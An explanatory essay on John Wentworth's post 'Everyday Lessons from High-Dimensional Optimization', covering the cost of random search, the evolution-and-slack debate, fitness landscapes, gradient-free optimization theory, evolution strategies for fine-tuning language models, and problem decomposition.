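# John Wentworth's "Everyday Lessons from High-Dimensional Optimization"

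## The post and its case against random guessing

"Everyday Lessons from High-Dimensional Optimization" is an essay by John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). It appeared on 6 June 2020 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. Optimization here means searching for a better version of something, such as a bridge, a web page or a plan for the day. Wentworth argues that trial and error works well with two or three things to adjust but badly with thousands, because the hard part is then knowing which change to make. Wentworth proposes learning how the parts of the thing affect each other and spending effort on the parts that matter.

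Readers liked the post, which has 165 points and 44 comments in LessWrong's archive. A moderator added it to the site's curated list, expecting to link to it often "when trying to explain why blind empiricism fails". When members later reviewed the year's posts, the overview *2020 Review Article* put it under "Gears", a LessWrong word for models of how a thing works inside. The overview summarizes the post as saying that people's sense of dimension comes from low-dimensional space, while much of their planning happens in high-dimensional space. The post probably didn't reach the review's final vote. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, members nominated 400 posts and only the 121 with at least one written review went to that vote, and the archive lists no review of Wentworth's.

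The post opens with three examples, which are enough to introduce the vocabulary. Even a small footbridge has thousands of variables, including its overall shape, the position of each component, and the size and material of every beam and rivet. A variable that the designer can change independently is a dimension, and a problem with n of them is n-dimensional. A website owner who wants more sign-ups can vary the wording, the pictures, the colours, and the position of every button. Putting up a version and counting the sign-ups is one evaluation, a single test of how good a design is. An owner who uses only the count, and no idea of why visitors sign up, is treating the site as a black box.

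The last example is a startup founder planning an ordinary workday, with dozens of people to talk to, dozens of subjects to raise with each, and emails, code and plans to write. The gradient is the mixture of small shifts, such as a little more time with one engineer and a little less email, that would improve the day fastest. Finding it by experiment is slow, since each trial takes a day.

### How designs multiply

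Random guessing is the crudest form of trial and error. You make up a complete design at random, test it, and keep it only if it beats the best so far. Then you make up another without regard to the last. Wentworth grants that this works well for choosing soap, where the brand is the only variable. If a shop stocks ten brands, you can try them all with ten purchases.

If each of n variables has k possible values, there are kⁿ designs, so the number of designs grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten values each, two variables give 100 designs and three give 1,000. A hundred variables with only two values each give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer testing a billion designs a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Wentworth considers 100,000 variables. With two values each, the number of designs has about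 30,000 digits and is far larger than the number of electrons in the universe.

The number of possible designs does not quite prove the case against random guessing, because the length of the search depends on the share of designs that are good enough. If that share is p, the search takes 1/p evaluations on average, whatever n is. If one random bridge in fifty were safe to walk on, finding a safe one would take fifty tries on average, however many bridges were possible. One reader of the post made a similar objection, that blind guess-and-check can be perfectly valid when the standard is low, even if the set of possibilities is large. Wentworth replied that a person who wants an acceptable design searches in the same way as a person who wants the best one, and merely stops sooner. That is true of the procedure, but the time it takes depends on when the person can stop.

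The expected number of random tries grows exponentially with the number of variables that must be right together, rather than with the total number of variables. If only ten of the hundred two-way choices matter, and all ten must be right, one random design in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, passes. If all hundred must be right, one in 1.3 × 10³⁰ passes. In a bridge, where one bad joint can bring down the rest, a great many variables must be right together, so Wentworth's conclusion holds for the kind of problem the post is about. It does not extend to making random changes to a current design and keeping those that help. That method is slow, but it can work because it builds on each success.

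### The eye with three useless parts

Wentworth's less obvious example is a disagreement with Scott Alexander's *Studies On Slack* (2020), which had appeared on LessWrong three and a half weeks earlier. Alexander imagines a planet of eyeless animals. To evolve an eye, they need Part 1, Part 2 and Part 3, in that order, and each part arises through rare mutations. The parts do nothing until all three are in place, and each one makes the animal need 1% more food. Under perfect competition, an animal with Part 1 always loses to its neighbours without it, so no eye ever evolves. Under weaker competition, such as when a disaster has emptied the land and there is food for everyone, the animal may survive long enough to have a descendant with Part 2. Alexander calls this relief from pressure "slack".

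Alexander compares the situation to water in a puddle separated from a deep pit by a low hillock. The water never reaches the pit because it can't flow uphill, but a little randomness would get it over the hillock. He concludes that some competition, but not the maximum, is best. With no competition, a few animals might drift into having eyes, but the eyes would not spread.

Wentworth objects that the picture has only one dimension. A genome can change in hundreds of thousands of places, so there are hundreds of thousands of ways to step away from "no eye", and as many from each state after that. Without selection, a population wanders among them all, and almost none of that wandering leads to an eye. On this account, the small benefits of a partial eye matter mainly because they give evolution a direction, by keeping alive the lineages that have already taken a right step.

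A toy calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose each of the three parts needs one particular mutation out of 100,000. Blind search has to find all three at once, among 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, combinations. If each part helps its owner as soon as it appears, and selection keeps it, the search takes about 100,000 trials per part, or 300,000 in all, which is about three billion times fewer. The calculation simplifies heavily. It assumes that every mutation is equally likely, that only one will do for each part, that the order is fixed, and that selection never loses a useful mutation. In nature, chance eliminates most useful mutations while they are still rare, and many trials happen at once.

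The figure of 10¹⁵ overstates the wait in Alexander's example because it treats every trial as a fresh guess at all three parts. A lineage with Part 1 survives for a while, and every birth in it is another chance at Part 2. If each part means 1% fewer surviving offspring, a lineage with one part runs to about 100 animals on average before it dies out (1 divided by 0.01), and a lineage with two parts to about 50. The expected wait for a whole eye is then 10¹⁵ divided by 100 × 50, or 2 × 10¹¹ births. Slack shortens the wait further. If competition relaxes until the disadvantage is a tenth as large, lineages average ten times as many animals at both stages, and the wait falls a hundredfold, to 2 × 10⁹ births.

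So slack shortens the search a good deal, even in Wentworth's many-dimensional setting. The search is still nearly 7,000 times longer than one in which every part gives an advantage as it is added, and the gap grows with each further part. An eye with ten parts would take about a million trials with selection at each stage. Without that selection, it would take around 4 × 10²⁸ births, even at the relaxed level of competition.

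Wentworth's reply therefore shows that partial benefits guide a search, but not that slack is useless. It refutes the case for uniformly random exploration, which Alexander had already set aside in the remark about no competition at all. The remaining complaint is about emphasis, that slack lets a search cross a dip but doesn't help it find which of a hundred thousand dips is worth crossing. This complaint doesn't seem to me to depend on any biology.

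A commenter on *Studies On Slack* makes the same complaint, almost word for word, and applies it to research. Alexander credits the record of Bell Labs (the transistor, the laser, information theory) to its parent company's monopoly, which freed it from worry about next year's profits. The commenter replies that nearly all random research directions are worthless, and that Bell succeeded because it aimed its research at its own business. Another reader thinks Bell put most of its effort into hiring people with good taste and ability, which the commenter counts as one more way to filter directions. A third quotes a passage, attributed to the Bell Labs president James Fisk, according to which managers would eventually ask researchers whose new line did not interest the company to return to work that did, or leave. Bell's scientists evidently had both slack and direction, so the example is a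 poor one for choosing between them.

### Whether partial steps pay

Biologists use fitness landscapes to study how often a half-finished improvement is worth having. A fitness landscape assigns every variant of a gene or organism a height equal to its fitness, and selection moves a population uphill. Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1932. According to *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023), he worried from the start that selection would leave a species stuck on the nearest peak, unable to reach innumerable higher ones.

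The closest thing to a test of Alexander's eye example comes from computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processing time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), rewarded such programs for performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, which marks the places where two strings of bits agree, is at least 16 mutations away from the ancestral program. With rewards for all nine functions, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When the researchers withdrew the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, 34% of populations still evolved it, so no single simpler function was essential. When they rewarded only EQU, with no benefit for the simpler functions, none of 50 populations evolved it.

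The experiment also gives Alexander some support. In one population, a mutation that cut fitness by more than half came immediately before the mutation that produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful one, EQU vanished. Three of the 23 successful lineages depended on a harmful mutation in this way. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) compared populations of digital organisms in which harmful mutations were disallowed with unrestricted ones. The unrestricted populations ended up fitter, having crossed fitness valleys that were otherwise impassable.

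Weaker selection in general has had more modest success. Chance matters more in small populations, so population size roughly controls the strength of selection. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* simulated adaptation on eight landscapes measured in experiments. The average height that populations reached mostly rose with their size. Only two of the eight landscapes showed Alexander's happy medium, with a notable maximum at an intermediate size.

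The most detailed evidence from a living organism comes from *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), in which Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues varied nine nucleotides, the letters of DNA, in a gene of the bacterium *E. coli*. The gene codes for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. Four possible letters at nine positions make 4⁹, or 262,144, variants. This kⁿ is small enough that they could measure 99.7% of the variants in the presence of the drug. The enzyme did not work in 93% of the variants. The landscape had 514 peaks, 408 of them with lower fitness than the ordinary gene, which looks like what Wright feared.

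The researchers then used a computer to simulate a million populations evolving on this landscape, which they had measured in bacteria. Each population started from a randomly chosen variant and moved by single mutations, and the probability of each step depended on how much it improved fitness. Despite the many low peaks, 76.5% ended on one of the 74 high ones, where resistance is at least a hundred times that of the ordinary gene. A fuller simulation of 2,600 populations, with competing individuals, gave 73.1%. Andreas Wagner, one of the researchers, was referring to these simulations when he quoted "seventy-five percent" in Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to ‘Peak’ Fitness*.

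The successful walks took between five and six mutations on average. Each variant has 27 neighbours one mutation away, so a searcher who tested every neighbour at every step would need about 150 tests. A random guess lands on a high peak about once in 3,500 tries. The advantage over guessing is modest because the landscape is small. Each extra nucleotide would add three neighbours and multiply the number of variants by four.

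Papkou and colleagues drew their starting points only from a connected region holding 52% of the variants, which matters for Wentworth's argument. They left out the broken variants whose neighbours were all broken too. No single mutation restores the enzyme in those variants, so selection has no improvement to favour, much as with Alexander's animals. If every variant outside the region counts as a failure, the success rate drops to about 40%. The higher figure is fairer for evolution, since a living bacterium starts with a working gene, but the lower one is closer to the truth for a designer who starts from something random.

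The first step toward the high peaks was also unusually clear. Either of two similar amino acids at one position was enough to put a variant on their slopes, and 78% of the walks that reached those peaks began by acquiring one of these amino acids. Papkou and colleagues warn that nine letters of one gene are a tiny sample, and that sites whose parts interact more strongly may be harder to navigate. Quanta Magazine points out that a different dose or temperature would also produce a different landscape. The review *How far can you go?* describes another study in which the highest peak was accessible from most starting sequences, but that study concerned the same enzyme, so it adds little about others.

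High dimension may even make it easier to avoid getting stuck on small hills. One reader of Alexander's essay argued, drawing on machine learning, that a search is stuck only if it can't improve along any dimension, which becomes rarer as dimensions are added. The biologist Sam Scarpino made a related point to Quanta Magazine, that an accessible path is more likely to exist in a high-dimensional landscape. If that is right, the extra dimensions that ruin random guessing make it easier to climb by small steps, and the hillock in Alexander's picture is an obstacle partly because the picture has only one dimension to search. In the *E. coli* landscape, however, direct uphill paths were plentiful, and detours around the dips played no major part.

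## How much slower it is to search in random directions

Random-direction search starts from an existing design. You make a random change and test the result. If the change helped, you keep going in the same direction until it stops helping. If it didn't, you undo it and try another. Wentworth calls this "e-coli optimization", after the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which finds food in much the same way. It swims in a roughly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a new random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food around it is rising.

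Wentworth grants that the method works on black boxes and can work wherever a path of small improvements leads to the goal, but it is slow. To estimate how slow, he imagines a tilted plane in n dimensions, where lower is better. One direction runs straight downhill, and the n − 1 directions at right angles to it are level. Someone who walks one metre along each direction in turn walks n metres and descends during only one of them, so about 1/n of the effort is useful. The wasted share is 50% in two dimensions, about 67% in three and 99.9% in a thousand. Similarly, if one strut of a bridge fails under load, a designer who changes struts at random will probably change hundreds of sound ones first.

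### What a random step achieves

One reader objected that about half of all small random steps help, however many dimensions there are. This is true because every direction that leads up a slope has an opposite that leads down. Wentworth replied that the objection leaves out how much each step helps. In a thousand dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly level, so the half of the steps that go down usually descend very little.

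The commenter Unnamed calculated how much progress a step in a random direction makes. Wentworth considered changing one variable at a time, whereas a random direction changes all of them. The diagonal from (0, 0, …, 0) to (1, 1, …, 1) has length √n, so a step of length one along it moves 1/√n along each variable, including the one that matters. In a thousand dimensions, that is about 3% of what the best step would achieve, compared with Wentworth's 0.1%. (A typical random direction does slightly worse, at about 0.8/√n.) Unnamed concluded that anyone exploring more or less at random should change many things at once.

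Wentworth agreed with the mathematics, but had cut a passage about it from a draft because straight-line distance "basically never" makes sense in real problems with many variables. It makes sense for *E. coli*, which spends energy roughly in proportion to the distance it swims. Elsewhere the units are arbitrary. Multiplying one variable by 12, another by 0.01 and a third by 100 million makes a step of "one unit" enormous along some variables and negligible along others. A reader suggested taking logarithms, which turn a change of units into a shift that cancels out. Wentworth replied that a more complicated transformation of each variable would bring the difficulty back.

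Another reader pointed out that altering a bridge design takes less effort than testing it, because the designer has to build or simulate the whole bridge whether one beam has changed or all of them. *E. coli* is unusual because testing takes it almost no effort and moving takes a lot. The reader offered this in support of Wentworth, since n tiny separate changes would need n tests. But it also supports Unnamed, because a step that changes every variable is no harder to test than a step that changes one.

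If you can go any distance, you can no longer use the tilted plane to work out how much slower random search is, because you can make up for a poor direction by going further. In practice, the ground curves, which limits how far you can go.

### A bowl instead of a plane

The following example, which is not from the post or its comments, shows the effect of curvature. Suppose the goal is to minimize f(x) = |x|², the squared distance from the bottom of a perfectly round bowl in n dimensions. Each step picks a random line through the current point and moves to the lowest point on it, which is called a line search. If the line makes an angle θ with the direction of the bottom, the step cuts f by a fraction cos²θ. The average of cos²θ over all directions is exactly 1/n, because the squared cosines for n perpendicular directions add up to one.

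On average, m line searches therefore reduce f to (1 − 1/n)ᵐ of its starting value. With n = 1,000, halving f takes about 693 line searches. The gradient of f is 2x, so one gradient step of the right length reaches the minimum.

The plane gives 1/√n and the bowl gives 1/n because a poor direction reduces only the slope on the plane, but both the slope and the useful distance on the bowl. The slope along the line is gentler by a factor of about √n in both cases. On the bowl, the useful distance is also shorter by about √n, since a path that runs mostly sideways soon starts to climb, and progress is proportional to the slope times the distance. So Wentworth's 1/n is about right when we count tests and the ground curves, even if variables are mixed and distances make sense, though the tilted plane doesn't explain it.

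*Gradientless Descent* (Golovin, Karro and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for bowls that are not round. A random step of a suitable length, which shrinks as 1/√n, has a fair chance of cutting the remaining gap by a fraction of at least 1/(5nQ). Q is the condition number, the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest. It is 1 for a round bowl and large for a long, narrow valley.

Wentworth suggested, without working it out, that the condition number was probably the right way to express the problem with units, and this formula supports that. Measuring one variable in centimetres instead of metres makes its numbers 100 times larger and its curvature 10,000 times smaller, so a round bowl becomes a valley with Q = 10,000. But ordinary gradient descent also slows in proportion to Q, so badly chosen units do not explain why searching in random directions is slower.

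### What a gradient costs

The comparison on the bowl favors the gradient because it doesn't count the tests needed to find it. With a black box, the usual method is finite differences, which means testing the current design, then changing each variable slightly in turn and testing again. That takes n extra tests. On the thousand-dimensional bowl, about 1,000 extra tests and one step are enough to reach the bottom. Each random line search needs two new tests to fit a parabola, so random search takes about 1,400 tests just to halve f.

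Gradient descent does best in a round bowl. In a narrow valley, it takes a number of steps proportional to Q, and each step requires n + 1 tests, so the total number of tests grows as nQ, as it does for random steps. More refined methods of estimating gradients can reduce this to n√Q, which is still proportional to n. So when the function is a black box that we can only test, following the gradient is not dramatically better than trying random directions.

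Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, works backwards through a record of the steps the computer took from the inputs to the result, to find how much each input contributed. A reader asked whether gradient descent was a black-box method, and Wentworth replied that it depends on how you compute the gradient. If a function has n inputs and one evaluation takes m computing steps, finite differences take about m × n steps, while backpropagation takes a small multiple of m. For a network with seven billion adjustable numbers, finite differences need seven billion extra runs, while backpropagation takes about as much computation as a few runs. This is the clearest support for Wentworth's view that it is worth using the structure of a system, because nearly all of the saving comes from using the function's internal steps.

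### Simulated annealing

One reader proposed simulated annealing as a counterexample. This method also makes random changes, but it sometimes keeps one that makes the design worse. The probability of keeping such a change is e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the size of the loss and T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. The method may therefore accept almost any change early in the search, but it accepts almost only improvements near the end. The reader noted that it had worked well for designing computer chips, where a computer can test an enormous number of designs quickly and accurately.

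Wentworth replied that annealing is in effect e-coli optimization with a varying step size, and that people exaggerate its ability to find the best design. It can get over small bumps, but the landscape as a whole must still be roughly bowl-shaped. If the best designs lie in narrow, deep wells surrounded by hills, nothing guides the search towards them, so it may take exponentially long.

The temperature controls which changes the search accepts, not how large they are. That doesn't help the reader's case, because accepting changes more readily doesn't make the proposed changes point in a better direction. Wentworth conceded that black-box search is reasonable for chips when there is an accurate simulator that takes little compute to run. But the post is mainly about how people solve problems, and people can't run millions of tests.

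### Whether the penalty is unavoidable

Mathematicians have studied this slowdown for decades in the field of zeroth-order, or gradient-free, optimization. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (Yue, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual result that, in n dimensions, a standard random-direction method is n times slower than gradient descent. Informally, this is because a gradient supplies n numbers, while a test supplies only one.

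The same factor appears when the landscape has kinks and many dips and each test result is noisy. Earlier methods for this case needed a number of tests proportional to n^(3/2). Kornowski and Shamir (2024), in *An Algorithm with Optimal Dimension-Dependence for Zero-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, reduced this to n, which is the best possible even for smooth landscapes. They also point out that many of the tests can run at the same time. With about n tests per round, the number of rounds no longer depends on n, although the total number of tests still grows with n. A website with enough visitors to try a thousand versions at once could save time this way, but it would need just as many visitors in total.

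Making the tests noise-free doesn't help much, even though a single exact number can carry information about every variable at once. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) showed this in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* for convex functions, which have no separate dips to get stuck in, with a limit on their steepness. Gradient methods need about 1/ε² steps to get within ε of the minimum. Any method that uses only exact test results needs about n/ε² tests on some of these functions, apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of variables. If ε is smaller than 1/√n, the bound levels off at about n².

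These are worst cases. Golovin and colleagues also studied functions of n variables that depend on only k combinations of them. For these functions, the number of tests grows as k log n, even if the searcher doesn't know which combinations matter.

Suppose that only ten of the bowl's thousand variables affect f. A random line changes all thousand, but only the change in those ten matters, and it is in a random direction in ten dimensions. Each line search then cuts f by a tenth on average, so halving it takes about seven searches instead of 693. Changing one randomly chosen variable at a time would still take 693, because 99 choices in 100 do nothing. Unnamed's advice to shake up many things at once is therefore very good here, provided that the irrelevant changes are harmless. They are not harmless on a bridge, where a designer who alters every beam at random to fix one strut will probably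 weaken something else.

Real problems rarely divide so neatly into variables that matter and variables that don't. Yue and colleagues measure effective dimension more gradually, by summing the curvatures in all n directions. If most directions are nearly flat, this sum is far smaller than n times the largest curvature, and for some methods and functions it replaces n in the formula for the number of steps needed. They suggest this explains practical successes that were puzzling under the older theory. For example, a few hundred steps can alter an image with thousands of pixels so that a classifier mislabels it.

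### Seven billion dimensions

Large language models are the hardest test of Wentworth's argument. They have billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text (pretraining) and then adjust it for particular tasks (fine-tuning), normally using backpropagation for both. If search slowed as the number of weights grew, fine-tuning by trial and error would be infeasible.

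Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained models with billions of weights by searching in random directions. In each round, their method makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to every weight of each copy, and scores the copies on the task. It then adds a weighted average of the 30 sets of noise to the model, which moves it towards the copies that scored above average and away from the others. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, a model with seven billion weights improved from 31.2% to 66.8%. The standard methods, PPO and GRPO, reached at most 55.1%. Earlier work with evolution strategies had used 10,000 or more copies per round for models a thousand times smaller.

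PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods, use backpropagation, but they have to estimate from a sample of the model's answers which changes will raise the score. Their gradients are therefore noisy too, so the result does not show that random directions beat an exact gradient.

It is still surprising that the method works. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model of the same size on small Sudoku puzzles, using 15,000 noisy copies over 500 rounds. Finite differences would need seven billion tests for one gradient. On a round bowl with seven billion dimensions, halving f would take almost five billion random line searches.

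Dailey and colleagues calculate that the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit of useful movement. This matches Unnamed's formula of √n, reduced to √(n/30) by averaging over 30 copies. For most of the run, nearly every copy was worse than the model it came from, so a searcher who kept only changes that helped would have rejected almost all of them. The model still kept improving. In so many dimensions, all the random changes have almost the same length, so curvature lowers their scores by about the same amount, and the remaining differences in score still indicate which way is uphill. Smaller changes produced some better copies, but the model learned more slowly because small irregularities in the scores obscured those differences.

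The method still works because most of the sideways movement does little damage. In Dailey and colleagues' mathematical model, this damage is proportional to the sum of the curvatures divided by the number of copies. Yue and colleagues call that sum the effective dimension. Other work also suggests that it is small. *Lean Clients, Full Accuracy* (2026) measured the curvatures of an image-recognition network and found them heavily concentrated at zero. According to *Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2025), the theory behind MeZO, an earlier gradient-free method, guarantees success in high dimensions only if few directions have much curvature.

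So the fine-tuning results are consistent with Wentworth's argument, but they show that n is the wrong number to put into it. The number of variables is a poor guide to how hard a search will be unless most of them matter. *Hyper-ES* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly relies on that number when it calls direct evolution strategies "highly ineffective" for such models because random changes are nearly at right angles to any useful direction. Random changes do have this property, but Dailey and colleagues' model improved anyway. The remedy in *Hyper-ES* is still sensible. It uses short runs of backpropagation to find a few promising directions, then searches by trial and error over the 960 numbers that control how to combine them. This beat GRPO by about one percentage point with 10% fewer gradient updates.

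### What pretraining contributes

All these searches start from a model that backpropagation has already made competent, and Gan and Isola (2026) show in *Neural Thickets* how much this matters. They made 5,000 copies of a pretrained model, changed each one independently at random, kept the best 50 and let them vote on each answer. The vote was about as accurate as standard fine-tuning. The guesses were random, but they all stayed close to a model that was already good. The share of guesses that helped rose with the size of the model. Around untrained networks, good solutions were so rare that guessing was hopeless.

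Some of that success may have little to do with weights. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, left the model unchanged and added a random bias to the scores from which it chooses each next word. On most reasoning tasks this worked at least as well as changing all the weights, which suggests that much of the gain comes from producing varied answers and voting on them. Guessing also doesn't always work. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a search that tried 300 random changes per model. It found improvements on school mathematics problems in 12 of 18 models, but no improvements in any model on the three behaviours that only a narrow range of weights produces.

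Without pretraining, the search needs far more tests. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a language model from scratch with evolution strategies, using up to 1,048,576 copies per round, and found that large populations were necessary. The model did slightly better than one of a different design trained by backpropagation, so trial and error is possible even without pretraining if each test takes little enough compute. The number of copies needed also depends on how much each test reveals. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) contrasts earlier work that used a finely graded score, where one pair of copies was enough, with work where the score was only right or wrong, which seemed to need about 30 copies.

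Moving the weights in a direction that is flat for one task can still hurt performance on another. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO on four tasks. Evolution strategies matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy, but changed the weights about 90 to 107 times as much, mostly in a random walk. After training on all four tasks in turn, the model's score on a test of general knowledge had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, the score rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

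## Why understanding the parts is supposed to help

People can't run backpropagation on a steel bridge or a founder's workday, so they have to use what they know about how a problem works internally in some other way. When a reader asked for the post's main claim in one sentence, Wentworth answered that people must break a complex system into "sparsely-coupled low-dimensional subsystems" to reach a workable solution. A subsystem is low-dimensional if it has few variables, and subsystems are sparsely coupled if each one directly affects only a few others. Splitting a system this way is called decomposition.

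Gears-level understanding is knowledge of a system's parts and how each affects the others. An engineer who can see which strut fails first changes that strut, and a programmer who traces a wrong result to one line of code changes that line. Gaining this knowledge takes a lot of work at first, because the engineer has to learn how loads travel through the bridge and the programmer has to read the program. Wentworth has elsewhere compared it to a capital investment, which is worthwhile only if you use it many times. He cites an experiment in which groups adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp faster. They found good settings by trial and error but hardly improved at predicting how other settings would do. They didn't need to make such predictions for one wheel on one ramp, but on a different ramp they might have had to start again, while someone who had worked out the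 physics could have recalculated.

Specialists in derivative-free optimization (DFO) give similar advice. The *DFO Manifesto*, a list of good practices by an optimization researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, tells users that unless their black box is completely black, they are "morally obligated to exploit all the structure" they can see.

### Testing the parts separately

Suppose a design has ten independent parts with ten possible settings each. If you can test each part alone, you need at most 10 × 10 = 100 tests. If you can test only the whole design, and learn only whether it works, you may need 10¹⁰ tests.

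Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion tries on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar needs about 500 tries.

The dials are just as independent in a sound safe as in a defective one, so independence alone doesn't reduce the number of tries. The burglar also needs a separate signal from each dial. A score for the whole design can provide such a signal for each part, for example when the score is the sum of what the ten parts contribute. You can then change one part at a time and keep its best setting. This takes 91 tests, one for the starting design and nine for each part, and doesn't require knowing how any part works. Black-box search can therefore achieve much of the reduction by itself when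 the problem happens to split along the variables it changes.

Understanding the parts helps when a failure doesn't reveal which part caused it. A collapsed bridge gives little indication of which strut failed, but an engineer who knows what load each strut should carry can find it by measuring them. With a thousand struts and ten possible sizes for each, changing one strut at a time could take 9,000 further tests. If the engineer knows which strut is at fault, it takes at most nine. A programmer who knows what a thousand-step calculation should have produced by the halfway point can check there and rule out half the steps. If the error persists once it appears, repeating this finds the faulty step within ten checks.

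Even a computer that searches by trial and error depends on people who understand the parts. Wentworth pointed out that its simulator and its measure of success must be right for every design it might try, and nobody can check every design individually. Chip engineers get around this by working out a design through reasoning, then having the computer look for a more efficient chip that does exactly the same thing.

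### When the parts interact

The saving shrinks quickly if the best setting for one part depends on the settings of others. Suppose the ten parts form separate groups of g parts, and you have to test every combination within each group. This takes (10/g) × 10^g tests, which is 500 for pairs, 200,000 for two groups of five, and the full 10¹⁰ for a single group of ten.

The arrangement of the interactions matters, as well as how many parts they connect. Suppose the ten parts form a chain, each interacting only with its neighbours, and the performance of the whole is the sum of how well each neighbouring pair works together. There are nine pairs with a hundred combinations each, so 900 tests cover every pair. You can then find the best design on paper by working along the chain. For each setting of the second part, you note the best setting of the first, then for each setting of the third, the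 best settings of the first two, and so on. The search is easy even though every part indirectly affects every other.

If every part interacts with every other part in this way, there are 45 pairs and 4,500 tests. That many tests is still manageable, but finding the best combination from the results may take an enormous amount of calculation. Understanding the parts then means less testing but more thinking, which is a gain for someone building bridges but may not be for someone writing software.

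Few real systems split perfectly. Simon calls those that come close "nearly decomposable". He describes a well-insulated building whose rooms have thick walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. Within hours, the cubicles in each room reach about the same temperature, almost regardless of the other rooms. Over days, the rooms affect one another, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough. An engineer can treat a bridge similarly by working on one section at a time and tracking the total load it passes to the next.

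Simon concedes that such systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable ones, but argues that they are common in nature because they form more easily. He imagines two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand parts. One builds stable units of ten parts and combines them, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. If there is a 1% chance of interruption as each part is added, Simon estimates that the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, which still supports his argument. The parable gives a reason to expect decomposition to work on things that grew or that people assembled in stages, but it doesn't show that it will work on a problem someone chose because it was hard.

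### The dispute over exploring and exploiting

The longest exchange under the post is with the reader who had offered simulated annealing as a counterexample. The reader came to use the term loosely, for any process that starts with a lot of random trial and error (exploring) and gradually settles on what works (exploiting), and argued that all reasoning works this way. Engineers, for example, try out rivets, concrete mixtures and beam angles, keep the good ones, and combine them into bridges that rarely collapse. The reader agreed that decomposition is useful but thought it added nothing fundamentally new, because people also discover how to decompose a problem by exploring and exploiting.

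Wentworth replied that gears-level reasoning does use trial and error, but only on small parts, and that the interesting work is accounting for how the parts affect each other. "Explore, then exploit" is also incomplete as a method because it doesn't specify which of a thousand directions to explore, or which way to go when exploiting.

The reader answered with a story about Jack, who wants a hobby. Jack tries baking bread, gets bored, and takes up Indian cooking. He chooses dishes by asking a friend who cooks, remembering restaurant meals, or opening a cookbook at random. These methods seem to give him direction, but people developed them through millennia of exploring new options and exploiting the ones that worked.

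Wentworth described how his girlfriend chose a hobby. She used to try hobbies at random. Together they listed what she had liked and disliked about earlier ones and turned the list into criteria, such as that the hobby should involve exercise or produce something she could show her friends. Then they looked for kinds of activity that would meet each criterion. Such criteria are constraints that narrow a search before anyone tries anything. If four criteria each independently ruled out three-quarters of 10,000 hobbies, about 39 would remain.

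The reader asked where the constraints came from. They argued that whoever invents the constraints, chooses among them and decides how to apply them is at some point picking from whatever comes to mind, so planning only moves the randomness up a level. Wentworth accepted most of this but denied that the higher level has the same problems as the lower one. He argued that constraints can guide the search for solutions and attempted solutions can guide the search for constraints, so there are only two levels and the searcher moves back and forth between them.

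In mathematics, the two levels are proofs and counterexamples. A counterexample to one proof strategy shows which strategies to avoid. A proof that works only under some assumption shows that any counterexample must violate that assumption, which narrows the search for one.

### Paths and walls

Three weeks after the post, Wentworth illustrated this with a maze in a short talk, *Mazes and Duality*. A chain of connected walls with a single gap divides the maze in two. Anyone crossing from one side to the other must go through the gap, so the problem splits into getting to the gap and getting from there to the exit. Knowing about the chain also helps with every other journey across the maze.

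To find the chain, Wentworth first draws a few rough paths from start to finish, going through walls where necessary. He then looks for a path along the walls from one side of the maze to the other. This wall path has to cross each rough path, and it can do so only where the rough path goes through a wall, so he looks there. Once he has a nearly complete chain of walls, he knows that a real path must go through a gap in it.

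A listener objected that in the worst case, no method can solve an N × N maze in fewer than about N² steps. Wentworth replied that real problems are rarely designed to be as hard as possible, and that their constraints usually involve few variables. For example, two neighbouring pieces of a bridge must connect, whatever the rest of the bridge looks like. His reply gives a reason to expect savings in practice, but it relies on the sparse constraints that the method was supposed to exploit. He had also said that finding the chain of walls may take as much work as solving the maze, so the method might save nothing on a single maze.

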